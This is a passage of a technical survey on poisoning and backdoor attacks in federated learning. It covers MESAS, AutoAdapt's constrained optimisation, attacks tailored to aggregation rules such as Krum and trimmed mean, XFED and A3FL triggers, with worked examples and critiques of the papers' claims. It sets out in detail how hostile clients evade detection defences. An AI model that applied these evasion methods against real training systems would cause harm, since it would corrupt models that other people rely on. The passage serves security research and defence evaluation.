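A defence can also fail even though it looks successful by backdoor accuracy alone. In FLTrust, the server trains a reference model on a small trusted dataset, here 100 pictures, and gives more weight to updates that resemble that model. The researchers adapted the hostile clients' last layers to an honestly trained model. Backdoor accuracy stayed low, but FLTrust gave seven of the eleven honest updates a weight of zero and gave the hostile updates higher weights than the honest ones.

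A simple defence that clustered updates by the cosine distances between them did worse, even though the attacker did not adapt to it. It left backdoor accuracy at 74.6%. The reported error rates imply that it kept all nine hostile updates and threw out nine of the eleven honest ones.

Unusual data caused similar failures. In one test, the researchers gave each client a random selection of classes in random proportions. Backdoor accuracy was 77.4% without a defence and between 52.8% and 89.6% with the competing defences. MESAS reduced it to 2.4%. Most of these defences failed even though the attacker had not adapted. Researchers who tested only adaptive attacks on such data could easily have attributed the failures to adaptation.

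MESAS probably discarded some honest updates to get this result. Averaging only the eleven honest updates would have given a main-task accuracy of 32.5% and a backdoor accuracy of 12.7%, which is this high because a model this poor makes many of the attacker's chosen errors by accident. With MESAS the figures were 37.5% and 2.4%, so the server cannot have kept exactly the honest updates. It most likely dropped some honest clients with unusual data, which happened to improve the model in this case.

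The advantage did not hold in every test on such data. In the first round of training, MESAS left a backdoor accuracy of 41.6% and a main-task accuracy of 35.1%, while FLTrust did better on both, with 23.0% and 57.3%. Krauß and Dmitrienko nevertheless write that MESAS outperforms the other defences there. The honest updates alone would have produced a backdoor accuracy of 38.0%, so the attack added little to the MESAS figure.

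### Attempts to adapt to MESAS

MESAS removes the backdoor in every column of the table, but the attackers in those columns had not adapted to all six of its measures. Replacing the last layer can evade FoolsGold, and adapting the Euclidean distance can evade Krum. The table is useful evidence that MESAS catches attacks designed for other defences, but it provides little evidence of how MESAS would perform against an attacker who has read its code.

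Krauß and Dmitrienko briefly describe their own attempts at this kind of attack. They brought the two distances, MIN, and MAX to ordinary values at the same time, but only with the rescaled losses, and the poisoned models then stood out in VAR and COUNT. In a few experiments they also adapted VAR, which greatly reduced main-task accuracy, but they never managed to add COUNT. They do not report the resulting accuracies or the number of attempts.

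This is reasonable evidence that rescaled losses are not enough to evade MESAS. In their abstract, Krauß and Dmitrienko make the stronger claim that MESAS is the first defence robust against strong adaptive adversaries. That is hard to reconcile with the definition, which allows the attacker any adaptation strategy and unlimited computing power, because they tested only the few strategies they thought of themselves. They concede that someone may find a better way to adapt to several measures at once, and suggest adding further measures if that happens.

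Another of their tests shows that filtering can discard most of the honest updates. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. MESAS reduced backdoor accuracy to 3.7%, compared with 38.9% without a defence. But the paper also reports an error rate of 81%, which corresponds to rejecting nine of the eleven honest updates, so the new global model was an average of only two clients' updates. Krauß and Dmitrienko attribute this to an honest outlier in a round where attackers already made up close to half of the clients, and they could not reproduce it on purpose. An attacker who learned how to do so could slow training down without having any updates accepted.

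The results were otherwise similar in spot checks with three other random seeds. MESAS also classified every update correctly in a test on text, where the backdoor made the model label sentences beginning with "Hey!" as negative. In the default scenario, MESAS took 24.4 seconds per round, compared with 0.1 seconds for plain averaging and 25.1 for FLTrust.

### AutoAdapt

Krauß and Dmitrienko soon worked with two co-authors on a better optimisation method, AutoAdapt. They present it as a more reasonable basis for defining adaptive attackers and as a new baseline for testing defences. AutoAdapt is designed to keep each measure within the range that honest clients produce, rather than pull it towards one target value.

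The attacker first trains honest models on the clients it controls and records the lowest and highest value of each detection measure. Two honest models are enough to define a range, but the attacker has to repeat this step in every round because the range changes. It then trains the poisoned model without restricting these measures, which in the main tests lasted for seven of the ten passes over the data. For the remaining passes, it also requires every measure to stay within its range.

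Each range gives two constraints. If a measure has the value $m$ and honest models range from $m_{\min}$ to $m_{\max}$, the attacker needs

$$m_{\min} - m \le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad m - m_{\max} \le 0 .$$

The toy case used for the weighted loss also shows how the method enforces the constraints. The attacker's loss is $(x-10)^2$, and the server accepts values from 1 to 3. The lower limit has no effect because the attacker wants a large $x$. The upper limit is the constraint $h(x) = x - 3 \le 0$, and the $x$ that meets it with the lowest loss is 3.

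An ordinary penalty never quite gets there. If the attacker adds $\tfrac{a}{2}\max(0, x-3)^2$ to the loss, the minimum lies at

$$x = 3 + \frac{14}{2+a} .$$

With $a = 2$ this gives 6.5, with $a = 12$ it gives 4, and with $a = 68$ it still gives 3.2. Only an infinite penalty would bring $x$ down to 3, and very large penalties cause ill-conditioning.

The augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, solves this by adding a second quantity, the multiplier. At $x = 3$ the attacker's loss falls by 14 for each unit increase in $x$, so a multiplier of 14 cancels that slope and holds $x$ in place without an enormous penalty. The multiplier also measures how quickly the attacker's loss would fall if the server loosened the constraint. If the server accepted values up to 3.1, the loss could fall by about 1.4.

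The attacker does not need to know the right multiplier in advance. With one multiplier $\mu_j$ for each constraint $h_j$, it minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{1}{2a}\sum_j \left[\max\bigl(0,\ \mu_j + a\,h_j(x)\bigr)^2 - \mu_j^2\right]$$

and then adds $a\,h_j(x)$ to the multiplier of every constraint that the solution still violates. In the toy case with $a = 2$ and a multiplier of 0, the first solution is 6.5. That is 3.5 too high, so the multiplier rises to 7. The next solutions are 4.75 and 3.875, and the multiplier rises to 10.5 and 12.25. Each cycle halves the remaining gap, so $x$ approaches 3 and the multiplier approaches 14, while $a$ stays at 2. When training a neural network, the attacker does not wait for a full solution and updates the multipliers before each training step.

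Separate multipliers also remove the need for the rescaling factors of 2023. A multiplier keeps growing as long as its measure is out of range, though it grows slowly if the violation is a very small number.

Unlike the textbook method, AutoAdapt resets a multiplier to zero as soon as its constraint is satisfied. Krauss, König and colleagues (2024) explain why with a small example in *AutoAdapt*, the slides of their conference talk. A constraint is satisfied with 5 to spare, so $h = -5$, but its multiplier is still 6 from an earlier violation, and $a$ is 1. The textbook formula gives $6 - 5 = 1$, which is greater than zero, so the constraint keeps pushing although there is nothing left to correct. A measure with a lower and an upper limit can then overshoot and leave its range at the other end.

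In the toy case, the reset makes the attacker hover around the limit instead of settling on it. If $x$ falls to 2.9, the push of 14 vanishes and the attacker's own loss pulls $x$ back above 3, which starts the process again. AutoAdapt therefore keeps a copy of the best model so far, the one with the fewest violated constraints. Krauß and colleagues write that their method ensures a solution that meets all constraints, but the mathematical guarantee they cite applies only to the unmodified method. For neural networks, whose training is not a convex problem, the claim has to rest on experiments.

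### AutoAdapt's results

The main experiments used the same set-up as the test of the weighted loss against cosine distance, with the green-car backdoor and nine hostile clients out of 20. The model was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Each training step uses a small group of pictures, called a batch, and one pass over a client's data takes 40 batches.

With cosine distance as the only measure, the poisoned models were within the honest range after 4 to 7 batches. With Euclidean distance added, this took 5 to 15 batches. The researchers then applied the constraints to each of the seven layers separately. AutoAdapt met the 14 constraints for cosine distance alone within 1 to 5 batches. Using both distances on every layer doubled the number of constraints to 28 and required two to four full passes. The models still slightly violated two of the 28, with a total penalty on the order of $10^{-5}$,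 which Krauß and colleagues consider too small to detect.

The classical weighted loss handled one or two measures on the whole model or on a single layer. It failed when the constraints covered all layers, and in the cosine test it left the first layer visibly out of range. This failure is the best evidence for AutoAdapt, because the older method could not do the task. The claimed fifteenfold saving in testing time comes from a run that applied constraints only in the last of ten passes. Meeting all 28 constraints took up to four passes, so the saving would be smaller in the hardest case.

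Backdoor accuracy in the global model was 100% throughout these tests, but that figure may come from very few images. In the 2023 paper, every result for a comparable backdoor, based on cars in front of a striped wall, is a multiple of 20%, which suggests a test set of about five images.

Krauß and colleagues also used AutoAdapt to evade four working defences: FoolsGold, Krum, Multi-Krum and a simple clustering method based on cosine distance. The clustering method discarded one honest outlier and accepted the poisoned models, and both versions of Krum selected only poisoned models. But the cruder methods of 2023 had already defeated all four, so these runs do not show what AutoAdapt adds against a real defence. The paper explains how an attacker might apply AutoAdapt against several stronger defences, including FLTrust and DeepSight, but reports no tests.

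The paper neither tests MESAS nor cites it, although two of its authors had designed that defence. AutoAdapt handled the two distances, which the rescaled losses of 2023 could also manage, but it was not tried on VAR or COUNT, where those losses had failed. It needs a loss that training can reduce, so COUNT would be as much of an obstacle as before. AutoAdapt might do better on MIN and MAX, since models trained with the weighted loss showed abnormal spikes in their smallest and largest parameter changes, and Krauß and colleagues count this in AutoAdapt's favour.

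Staying within the honest range would also not be enough to pass MESAS, which tests how the values are distributed, because AutoAdapt's models tend to gather at the edge of the range. If the eleven honest values again run from 1.5 to 2.5 and the nine hostile updates all have the value 2.5, each hostile value is acceptable on its own. But the values below the median lie 0.5 away from it on average and those above it only 0.05 away, and the tests are designed to detect this kind of imbalance.

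Detecting the imbalance might not help the server, however, because the hostile updates would now fall into the larger cluster with the nearest honest ones, and the server would exclude honest clients from the lower end of the range. Unless another measure identified the attackers, their share of the remaining updates would grow, possibly beyond half. Krauß and colleagues suggest that an attacker can avoid the bunching by giving each hostile client a slightly different range, which would spread the values out and leave less for the tests to detect.

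## Fitting the attack to the server's aggregation rule

An untargeted attacker, who only wants to ruin the model, has a simpler task than a backdoor attacker because they don't have to preserve main-task accuracy. They look for the update that does the most harm after the server combines it with the others. In work on untargeted attacks, "adaptive" usually describes an attacker who solves this problem for the server's specific aggregation rule.

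Suppose each update is a single number and eight honest clients send values averaging 1.0. The server rejects anything more than 0.4 away from 1.0 and averages the rest. Two hostile clients with a static attack both send −5. This would drag a plain average down to −0.2, but the filter rejects both values and the average stays at 1.0. If the two clients know the filter, they can both send 0.6 instead, which passes and lowers the average to 0.92. With 9 hostile clients out of 20 (45%), the average falls to 0.82.

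If a share $q$ of the clients is hostile and the filter tolerates a distance $r$, the new average is

$$(1-q)\cdot 1.0 + q\,(1.0 - r) = 1.0 - qr ,$$

so the attackers can shift each round's result by the tolerance times the malicious share. This gives 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 in the first case and 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 in the second.

For simplicity, the example keeps the filter's centre at 1.0 whatever the attackers send. A real server has to estimate the honest average from all the updates it receives, including the hostile ones. If it centres the filter on the average of all updates, the attackers can move the centre towards their own values. Nine attackers among 20 clients could then send about 0.27 and pull the average down to 0.67, provided the honest values all lie close to 1.0.

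An average of 0.92 still moves the model in the right direction, but a little more slowly. The same shift does much more harm when honest clients barely agree. If their values average 0.1 and the tolerance is still 0.4, two attackers out of 10 reduce the average to 0.02, and nine out of 20 turn it negative. The damage a fitted attack can do therefore depends on the size of the tolerance relative to the honest clients' average.

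### Hiding in the spread of honest updates

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, exploited this. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs large changes to do harm. They instead made a small change to every parameter, within the range over which honest clients differ anyway. For each parameter $j$, all hostile clients send

$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j ,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the mean of the honest values, $\sigma_j$ is their standard deviation (a measure of their spread) and $z$ says how many standard deviations the attacker dares to move. The attacker estimates $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ from its own clients' data. This works because the paper assumes IID data, so a few clients are representative of the rest.

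To choose $z$, the attacker needs only the number of clients and the number it controls. In the paper's example, 24 of 50 clients are hostile, so two honest clients with even more extreme values would give the attackers' side a majority and make the hostile value the median. The formula therefore sets the hostile value at a level that about two clients in 50 should exceed, which gives $z = 1.75$. This reasoning comes from trimmed mean, but Baruch and colleagues sent the same values to every defence. They presented this as a strength, since the attacker doesn't have to know which defence the server uses.

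With 12 hostile clients out of 51, the formula gives a $z$ of only about 0.6, but the experiments used 1.5 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. At those values, the hostile clients could shift the median towards their updates but could not choose its value.

With 20% of clients hostile, the attack still cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 66% under Krum, 45% under trimmed mean, and 52% under Bulyan, which first selects updates as Krum does and then trims them. These must be relative losses, because the model reached only 59.6% without an attack. Accuracy under Krum therefore fell to about 20%.

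Plain averaging did best, losing only 28%. When a fifth of the clients shift their updates by one standard deviation, averaging reduces the shift to 0.2 standard deviations, which is again the tolerance times the malicious share. Krum can select a malicious update and apply the whole shift.

In a separate test, Baruch and colleagues shifted every client's update by half a standard deviation. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to the harder task, where honest clients' updates vary more and the attacker can therefore shift them further.

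### Optimising against a known rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, made the aggregation rule part of the attacker's calculation. Let $w$ be the global model that the server would compute in a round without an attack, and $w'$ the one it computes with the attack. The vector $s$ contains +1 for every parameter that would have increased and −1 for every one that would have decreased. The attacker chooses its updates to maximise

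$$s^{\top}(w - w') ,$$

which is largest when the attack pushes as many parameters as possible as far as possible against the direction of training. Since $w'$ depends on the server's formula, each rule needs its own solution.

Against Krum, the attacker has to get one of its own updates selected. It starts from the current global model and moves every parameter by $\lambda$ in the wrong direction. The other hostile clients send near-copies, which give this update close neighbours and therefore a low score. With 20 hostile clients out of 100, Krum scores each update by its distances to its 78 nearest neighbours. For the hostile update, 19 of those are near-copies, so only the distances to 59 honest updates add much to its score. The attacker simulates Krum with a large $\lambda$ and halves $\lambda$ until Krum selects the hostile update.

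Trimmed mean calls for a different attack, one that can worsen the result even if the server discards every hostile value. Suppose that eight honest clients want to change a parameter by −8, −7 and so on up to −1, an average of −4.5. Two hostile clients send 0, and the server drops the two highest and the two lowest values. That removes both hostile values but also −8 and −7, and the remaining six average −3.5. Sending 1,000 would have the same effect, which is why Fang and colleagues could prove that any values beyond the honest extreme are optimal. Their attack used values close to that extreme to avoid standing out.

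They distinguished attackers with full knowledge, who see every client's data and model, from attackers with partial knowledge, who see only the data and models of the clients they control. An attacker with partial knowledge has to guess the directions in $s$ from its own clients. For trimmed mean on MNIST, it guessed 72% of them correctly with 50 clients in the federation and 76% with 100.

The main experiments had 100 clients, 20 of them hostile, and moderately non-IID data. For a neural network trained on MNIST with Krum, the tailored attack raised the error rate from 0.11 to 0.75 with partial knowledge and to 0.77 with full knowledge. With random noise or label flipping, it was 0.10. Under trimmed mean, the tailored attack raised the error rate less, from 0.06 to 0.14 with partial knowledge and to 0.23 with full knowledge.

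Fang and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong rule, and found that knowing the rule mattered a great deal for their attacks. The tests used a simpler classifier and an attacker with partial knowledge. An attack built for Krum raised Krum's error rate from 0.14 to 0.70 but trimmed mean's only from 0.12 to 0.15. An attack built for trimmed mean had no effect on Krum but raised the median's error rate from 0.13 to 0.20.

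### Tailored and agnostic attacks

That conclusion did not survive a better attack. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, set out four kinds of attacker, according to whether the attacker knows the server's rule and whether it sees the honest updates. All four send an update of the same form,

$$\Delta = \bar\Delta + \gamma\, p ,$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average of the honest updates the attacker knows or can compute from its own data, $p$ is a harmful direction and $\gamma$ is how far to go in that direction.

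An attacker who knows the rule $A$ simulates it and looks for the $\gamma$ that moves the result furthest from the honest average:

$$\max_{\gamma}\ \bigl\lVert \bar\Delta - A(\text{hostile and honest updates}) \bigr\rVert .$$

This is the form for trimmed mean and the median. For rules that select updates, the attacker looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which the server still selects the hostile ones. Part of the improvement over Fang and colleagues comes from a finer search. If Krum accepts any deviation up to 3.9, an attacker who starts at 8 and halves each time tries 8, 4 and 2 and then stops, leaving almost half of the allowed deviation unused. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr go back up in ever smaller steps until they are close to 3.9.

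The attack's effect also depends on the direction $p$. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the attack reduced accuracy by 36.8 points when $p$ followed the spread of the honest updates, but by only 14.2 points when $p$ pointed opposite their average. On MNIST with Krum, pointing opposite the average raised accuracy by 4.7 points. An attacker who knows the rule can find a good direction by testing on a small simulated federation, for instance one with 20 honest and 4 hostile clients, before joining the real one.

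An attacker who doesn't know the rule can only assume that the server discounts outliers. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr propose two attacks for this case. In Min-Max, the hostile update's distance from any honest update may not exceed the largest distance between two honest updates. In Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates may not exceed the largest such sum for an honest update. Min-Sum is stricter and keeps the hostile update closer to the middle of the honest ones.

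The table below shows how many percentage points these attacks reduce accuracy by on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 20% of them hostile, and IID data. Where the attacker does not know the aggregation rule, the table gives the result for the more damaging of Min-Max and Min-Sum. AFA (adaptive federated averaging) drops updates whose angle to a weighted average of all updates is unusual.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Attacker knows rule and honest updates | Rule only | Honest updates only | Neither |
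|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 43.6 | 43.1 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 45.6 | 34.6 | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 45.8 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 38.7 |
| Median | 65.5 | 40.9 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 39.5 |
| AFA | 66.8 | 47.0 | 46.8 | 31.5 | 22.2 |

Trimmed mean lost 38.7 points to an attacker who knew neither the rule nor the honest updates. In the same setting, it lost only 15.8 points to the attack of Fang and colleagues, even when the attacker had complete knowledge. Fang and colleagues had used full knowledge to estimate an upper bound on the threat, but they had measured only the limit of their own method. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to them, since Shejwalkar and Houmansadr note that the older attack does better on non-IID data, which Fang and colleagues used in their tests.

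Seeing the honest updates usually helped attackers little here, because with IID data the hostile clients can estimate those updates well from their own data. Among attackers who knew the rule, the exception was against Bulyan, where the loss fell from 45.6 to 34.6 points without the honest updates. Against AFA, knowing the rule mattered more than seeing the updates. It added almost 25 points to the loss for an attacker without the honest updates, but added nothing against the median. Differences of a few points may be noise, because each figure is an average of three runs.

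The last two columns also overstate how well an attacker who doesn't know the rule would do. Against Krum, Min-Sum reduced accuracy by 30.2 points and Min-Max by only 13.7, but Min-Max was clearly better against trimmed mean. An attacker who doesn't know the rule can't tell which of the two to use, so the table understates the value of knowing the rule.

On realistic non-IID data, knowledge of the honest updates can matter much more. FEMNIST contains handwriting from 3,400 people, each treated as one client, and the server picked 60 of them per round. With Krum, an attacker who knew the rule and the honest updates lowered accuracy by 30.0 points, compared with 2.9 points for one who knew only the rule. But with Multi-Krum, the Min-Max attack lowered accuracy by 79.5 points even when the attacker knew neither the rule nor the honest updates. How much knowledge helps therefore depends on both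 the rule and the data.

The older attack of Baruch and colleagues was usually weaker than Min-Max or Min-Sum. Against Krum on a dataset of shopping records, it even raised accuracy by 15.8 points, apparently because its small shifts acted as useful noise. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested the attack both with and without full access to the honest updates, though they describe it as assuming that access, which is not how Baruch and colleagues presented it.

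They then designed a defence, DnC ("divide and conquer"). The server finds the direction in which the updates differ most and drops those that lie furthest out along it. On CIFAR-10, this limited the largest loss from any of their attacks to 6.1 points. The most damaging attack on DnC was one they had designed specifically against it, which they call "adaptive". They call their attacks on Krum and trimmed mean "tailored", but they made them with the same framework, so the two words describe the same method in their paper.

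### Concentrating the attack in part of the model

All of these attackers alter the whole update. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning with A Pill*, argue that this is wasteful, because some of a model's parameters matter much more than others and every needless change makes the update easier to detect. Their add-on confines an existing attack to a small part of the network, which they call the pill.

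The pill is a thin path through the network, with one neuron in each layer except the last two, which have one for each class. The attacker starts from a random neuron and follows the strongest connections at each layer. The attacker then runs the existing attack but keeps only the changes inside the pill, and fills in the rest of the update with an estimate of what an honest client would send. Over several rounds, it also weakens the connections between the pill and the rest of the network, so that honest training interferes less. It then rescales the two parts so that the update's angle and distance look ordinary.

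The hostile clients must cooperate to pool their honest updates for the estimate, but they do not need to know the server's rule. Guo and colleagues chose angle and distance because most defences rely on one or both.

The main test trained a model to classify small pictures of clothing, with 20% of the 50 clients hostile. Ordinary sign flipping left Multi-Krum's error rate at 0.108, about the same as without an attack. Sign flipping inside a pill raised it to 0.764. Sign flipping itself is static, so the increase came entirely from how the pill concentrated and disguised the attack.

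The pill does not always strengthen an attack. Against plain averaging, it reduced the error rate under sign flipping from 0.943 to 0.667, because there was no filter to evade and the pill only limited the damage. On IID data, it strengthened the attack in 23 of 28 combinations of attack and rule. In this test, the attack on trimmed mean with the pill left the error rate of FLDetector, a filtering defence, at 0.115, the same as without an attack. This contradicts Guo and colleagues' claim that every attack with a pill, apart from sign flipping, gets past all the defences. With only 10% of clients hostile, the average increase in the error rate fell from 0.274 to 0.144. On CIFAR-10, DnC was again the most robust defence, with error rates of 0.51 to 0.54 under the four enhanced attacks, compared with 0.44 without an attack.

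### Attackers who cannot cooperate

In the attacks described so far, the hostile clients share information. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) considers this unrealistic for large federations, because an attacker with 20% of a million phones would have to coordinate 200,000 devices without anyone noticing. In its scenario, malware infects the phones, and each one then works alone with its own data and the global models it receives from the server. It doesn't know the aggregation rule or any other client's updates.

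Such a client has to work out how far it can deviate without seeing how much honest clients differ. Mouri and colleagues use the global model's movement as a proxy, assuming that it moves in larger steps when the honest updates are larger or more spread out. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (2023) had already used past global models to estimate what an honest model would look like, while XFED uses them to set the size of the deviation.

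For each parameter, the client takes the median of the parameter's past changes and adds a multiple of their median distance from it. Suppose a parameter changed by 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 in the last five rounds. The median is 1.0 and the median distance from it is 0.1. With the multiple of 4 that Mouri and colleagues used, the result is 1.4. The client combines the results for all parameters into a vector, then moves its honest update in a harmful direction by the length of that vector. One unusual round hardly affects a median, so the estimate stays stable.

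Mouri and colleagues tested XFED with 20% of clients hostile. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy by 79.2 points under FLAME, a defence built against backdoors, while Min-Max lowered it by 34.1. Under trimmed mean, XFED lowered accuracy by 15.2 points and the attack of Fang and colleagues lowered it by 21.3, which shows some value in knowing the aggregation rule. On CIFAR-10, these two attacks had almost the same effect under trimmed mean, at 51.2 and 52.4 points, but under Multi-Krum XFED lowered accuracy by 21.9 points and the Fang attack by 12.6.

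These results are good evidence that hostile clients can do serious harm without cooperating, but weaker evidence that knowing the aggregation rule no longer matters. The only attack in the comparison that uses the rule is Fang and colleagues' attack, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had already outperformed by a wide margin. Mouri and colleagues included Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks but left out the stronger attacks from the same paper that are tailored to the rule.

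FLTrust, the defence in which the server trains a reference model on trusted data, lost only 7.4 points on MNIST and 8.8 on CIFAR-10. A client can use past global models to judge how far it can deviate, but they don't help it match the reference model while pushing the global model in the opposite direction. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust where the server can collect trusted data, although they object that this goes against the principle of leaving data with the clients. The trusted data must also be representative. On the shopping records, a more biased trusted dataset reduced accuracy from 73.9% to 61.9%.

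### Whether an attack that ignores the rule is adaptive

Krauß and Dmitrienko call an attack adaptive only if the attacker writes a loss for the deployed defence, which excludes attacks that use no knowledge of the aggregation rule. Under a looser definition, such an attack is adaptive if it fits its update to what honest clients send. Min-Max, XFED and the attack by Baruch and colleagues all do this, and none of them would work as a fixed vector chosen in advance.

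Attacks differ in whether their hostile updates would change if the server switched to another aggregation rule. Those of Fang and colleagues would change, because the rule is part of their calculation. Those of Baruch and colleagues would stay the same, given the same honest updates. XFED falls in between. A new rule would alter the steps that the global model takes and so, after some rounds, the size of the deviation, but the client never checks whether the server accepted its last update. It is most accurate to call the last two attacks adapted to honest behaviour and to robust rules in general, but not to the particular defence.

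Testing a defense only against attacks that aren't tailored to its aggregation rule can understate its vulnerability. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr gave the attacker no access to the honest updates, the attack of Baruch and colleagues lowered AFA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.5 points. Researchers who ran only that attack could have reported that AFA withstands an attack fitted to honest updates, but the attack tailored to AFA lowered its accuracy by 46.8 points.

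## Changing the attack during training or after exclusion

An attacker can also change its attack during training. Avent and colleagues note that this matters mainly if the attacker takes part repeatedly, through one client or several.

During training, a hostile client gets most of its information from the global model, since the difference between two versions reflects what the server did with the updates in between. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) bases a definition of adaptation on this access to the model. In static data poisoning, hostile clients alter their training data once, before the first round. In adaptive data poisoning, they may alter it in every round, depending on the current global model. In both cases they carry out the local training as instructed, so the only extra ability an adaptive client needs is to read the model and run its own code on it before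 training.

*Flamingo* (2023), which presents a protocol for secure aggregation, uses "adaptive" in a different, cryptographic sense, for an adversary that can change which parties it controls while the protocol runs. Flamingo's guarantees assume a static adversary, which controls the same parties in all rounds, while an earlier protocol allowed changes between rounds but not within one. A protocol that keeps clients' data private from an adversary that is adaptive in this sense may still offer no protection against poisoning.

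### Following the global model

Zhang, Jia and colleagues, in *A3FL* (2023), developed a backdoor attack that redesigns its trigger, the mark that activates the backdoor, each time a hostile client receives a new global model. They had noticed that a backdoor often works perfectly in the hostile client's own model but largely fails in the global one. In a test with plain averaging and five hostile clients, an earlier attack, F3BA, immediately reached 100% backdoor accuracy in the clients' own models but stayed below 20% in the global model for the first few rounds.

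An attacker who could predict the next few global models could choose a trigger that would still work in them. But the attacker sees neither the honest clients' data nor the server's formula. Zhang and colleagues therefore have it prepare for an unfavourable case, in which the server knows the exact trigger and trains the model to ignore it. The hostile client simulates this on its own machine. It copies the global model $w_t$ and trains the copy to classify pictures with the trigger correctly, which gives a second model $\tilde w_t$. It then looks for a trigger $\delta$ that works on both models:

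$$\min_{\delta}\ \ L(x \oplus \delta,\ c;\ w_t) + \lambda\, L(x \oplus \delta,\ c;\ \tilde w_t) .$$

Here $x \oplus \delta$ is a picture with the trigger added, $c$ is the class the attacker wants, and $L$ measures how far the model's answer is from that class, averaged over the client's pictures. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the second model counts.

Suppose trigger A has a loss of 0.1 on the current model and 2.0 on the copy, while trigger B has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. With $\lambda = 0$, the attacker chooses A. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the totals are 1.1 for A and 0.7 for B, so the attacker chooses B, which is slightly less effective now but more likely to survive further training.

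The client alternates between improving the trigger and training a copy of the global model to unlearn it. It lowers $\lambda$ as the copy becomes less similar to the global model, because a copy that has unlearned the trigger too thoroughly would make a good trigger harder to find. The client then puts the finished trigger on a quarter of its training pictures and trains with the same settings as an honest client. This attack closely fits the definition of adaptive data poisoning, but it does not fit Krauß and Dmitrienko's definition because the client does not write a loss for the deployed defence.

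The main tests used CIFAR-10 and a federation of 100 clients, 10 of which trained in each round. Training ran for 2,000 rounds, and the hostile clients attacked only in the last 100. The server would pick each client about ten times in that period, so even a lone attacker had several chances to redesign its trigger.

With norm bounding and one hostile client, A3FL reached a backdoor accuracy of 99.75%, while the best of four earlier attacks reached 13.9%. Zhang and colleagues also tested how long the backdoor lasted under norm bounding with five hostile clients. A3FL's backdoor accuracy was still above 80% 1,000 rounds after those clients stopped attacking, while accuracy for the other attacks soon fell below 50%. A3FL lowered main-task accuracy by at most 0.28 points under any of the defences in their comparison.

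Zhang and colleagues attribute this success to the simulated unlearning, but one of their own tests gives reason to doubt this. They varied the strength of the second term from 1 down to 0, where the attacker fits the trigger to the current global model alone. With norm bounding, the best and worst settings differed by only half a point of backdoor accuracy. Simulating the unlearning therefore added almost nothing to the attack's immediate success, although it may have helped the backdoor last.

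Without the second term, the attack fits a trigger to the current global model, as the best earlier attacks also did, according to Zhang and colleagues. The gap between 13.9% and 99.75% must then come mostly from other differences. A likely one is that the earlier attacks kept the hostile client's model close to the global model to avoid detection, a constraint that Zhang and colleagues say weakens a backdoor.

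It is also unclear how much of the 99.75% comes from poisoning. A carefully designed patch can cause an image classifier to make mistakes even if nobody has tampered with its training, and the search for $\delta$ is a search for such a patch. The default trigger covers 5 by 5 pixels of a 32 by 32 image. To measure the effect of the hostile updates, researchers would have to test the same trigger on a global model trained only by honest clients, a comparison the main results do not include. If the trigger worked there too, no aggregation rule could have stopped it, because the weakness would not have come from an update.

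### Small deviations that add up

An attacker can do more harm over many rounds by pushing the model in the same direction each time. In the earlier filter example, two hostile clients out of ten could shift each round's average by 0.08 without detection. Over 100 rounds, shifts in one direction would add up to 8, while shifts in random directions would largely cancel out and typically leave the model about 0.8 away from where it should be.

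Honest clients limit this drift because their updates pull the model back. If they undo a tenth of the accumulated error each round, a constant push of 0.08 per round moves the model to an error of 0.8, where the push and pull balance. Random pushes of the same size leave a typical error of about 0.18. The constant push therefore produces more than four times as much error, although no single update is more conspicuous.

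In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) showed that this is a general weakness of aggregation rules without memory. If a rule judges each round's updates without considering what the same clients sent before, attackers can coordinate small deviations over time, and the resulting error does not vanish however long training continues. The attack works because the whole sequence is planned, and attackers can fix that plan before the first round without any signal from the server.

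Their remedy is to use information from earlier rounds. Each client sends a running average of its recent gradients (its momentum), and the server limits how far any contribution may lie from the previous round's result. Averaging reduces the random differences between honest clients that hide the attacker, but it does not weaken a steady push. If each client gives the old average a weight of 0.9 and the new gradient 0.1, the random spread falls to about 23% of its former size. A filter that had to tolerate deviations of 0.4 then needs to tolerate only about 0.09, and the two attackers' shift per round falls from 0.08 to less than 0.02.

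Momentum does not shrink lasting differences between clients, so it helps less with non-IID data. It also requires clients to take part repeatedly, because a phone that trains once has no past updates to average. An attacker with many phones could still push the model in the same direction by using a different phone each time.

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) argue that the effects of earlier attacks partly cancel because those attacks compute a new harmful direction in every round. Their attacker instead picks a random plus or minus sign for each parameter at the start and keeps these signs throughout training. A random direction is harmful enough if the model moves far along it, because a trained model's parameters depend on one another.

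The attacker keeps the signs of the hostile updates fixed but changes their length. It checks whether the global model has moved in the chosen direction over the last few rounds. If it has not, the attacker makes the hostile updates smaller, because the server is probably filtering them out. The attack requires no knowledge of the aggregation rule or of honest clients' data, and Xie and colleagues report that it did more damage than earlier attacks under a range of robust defences. Unlike the attack that Karimireddy and colleagues analysed, it combines a fixed plan with a response to what the server does.

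### Learning from the server's reaction

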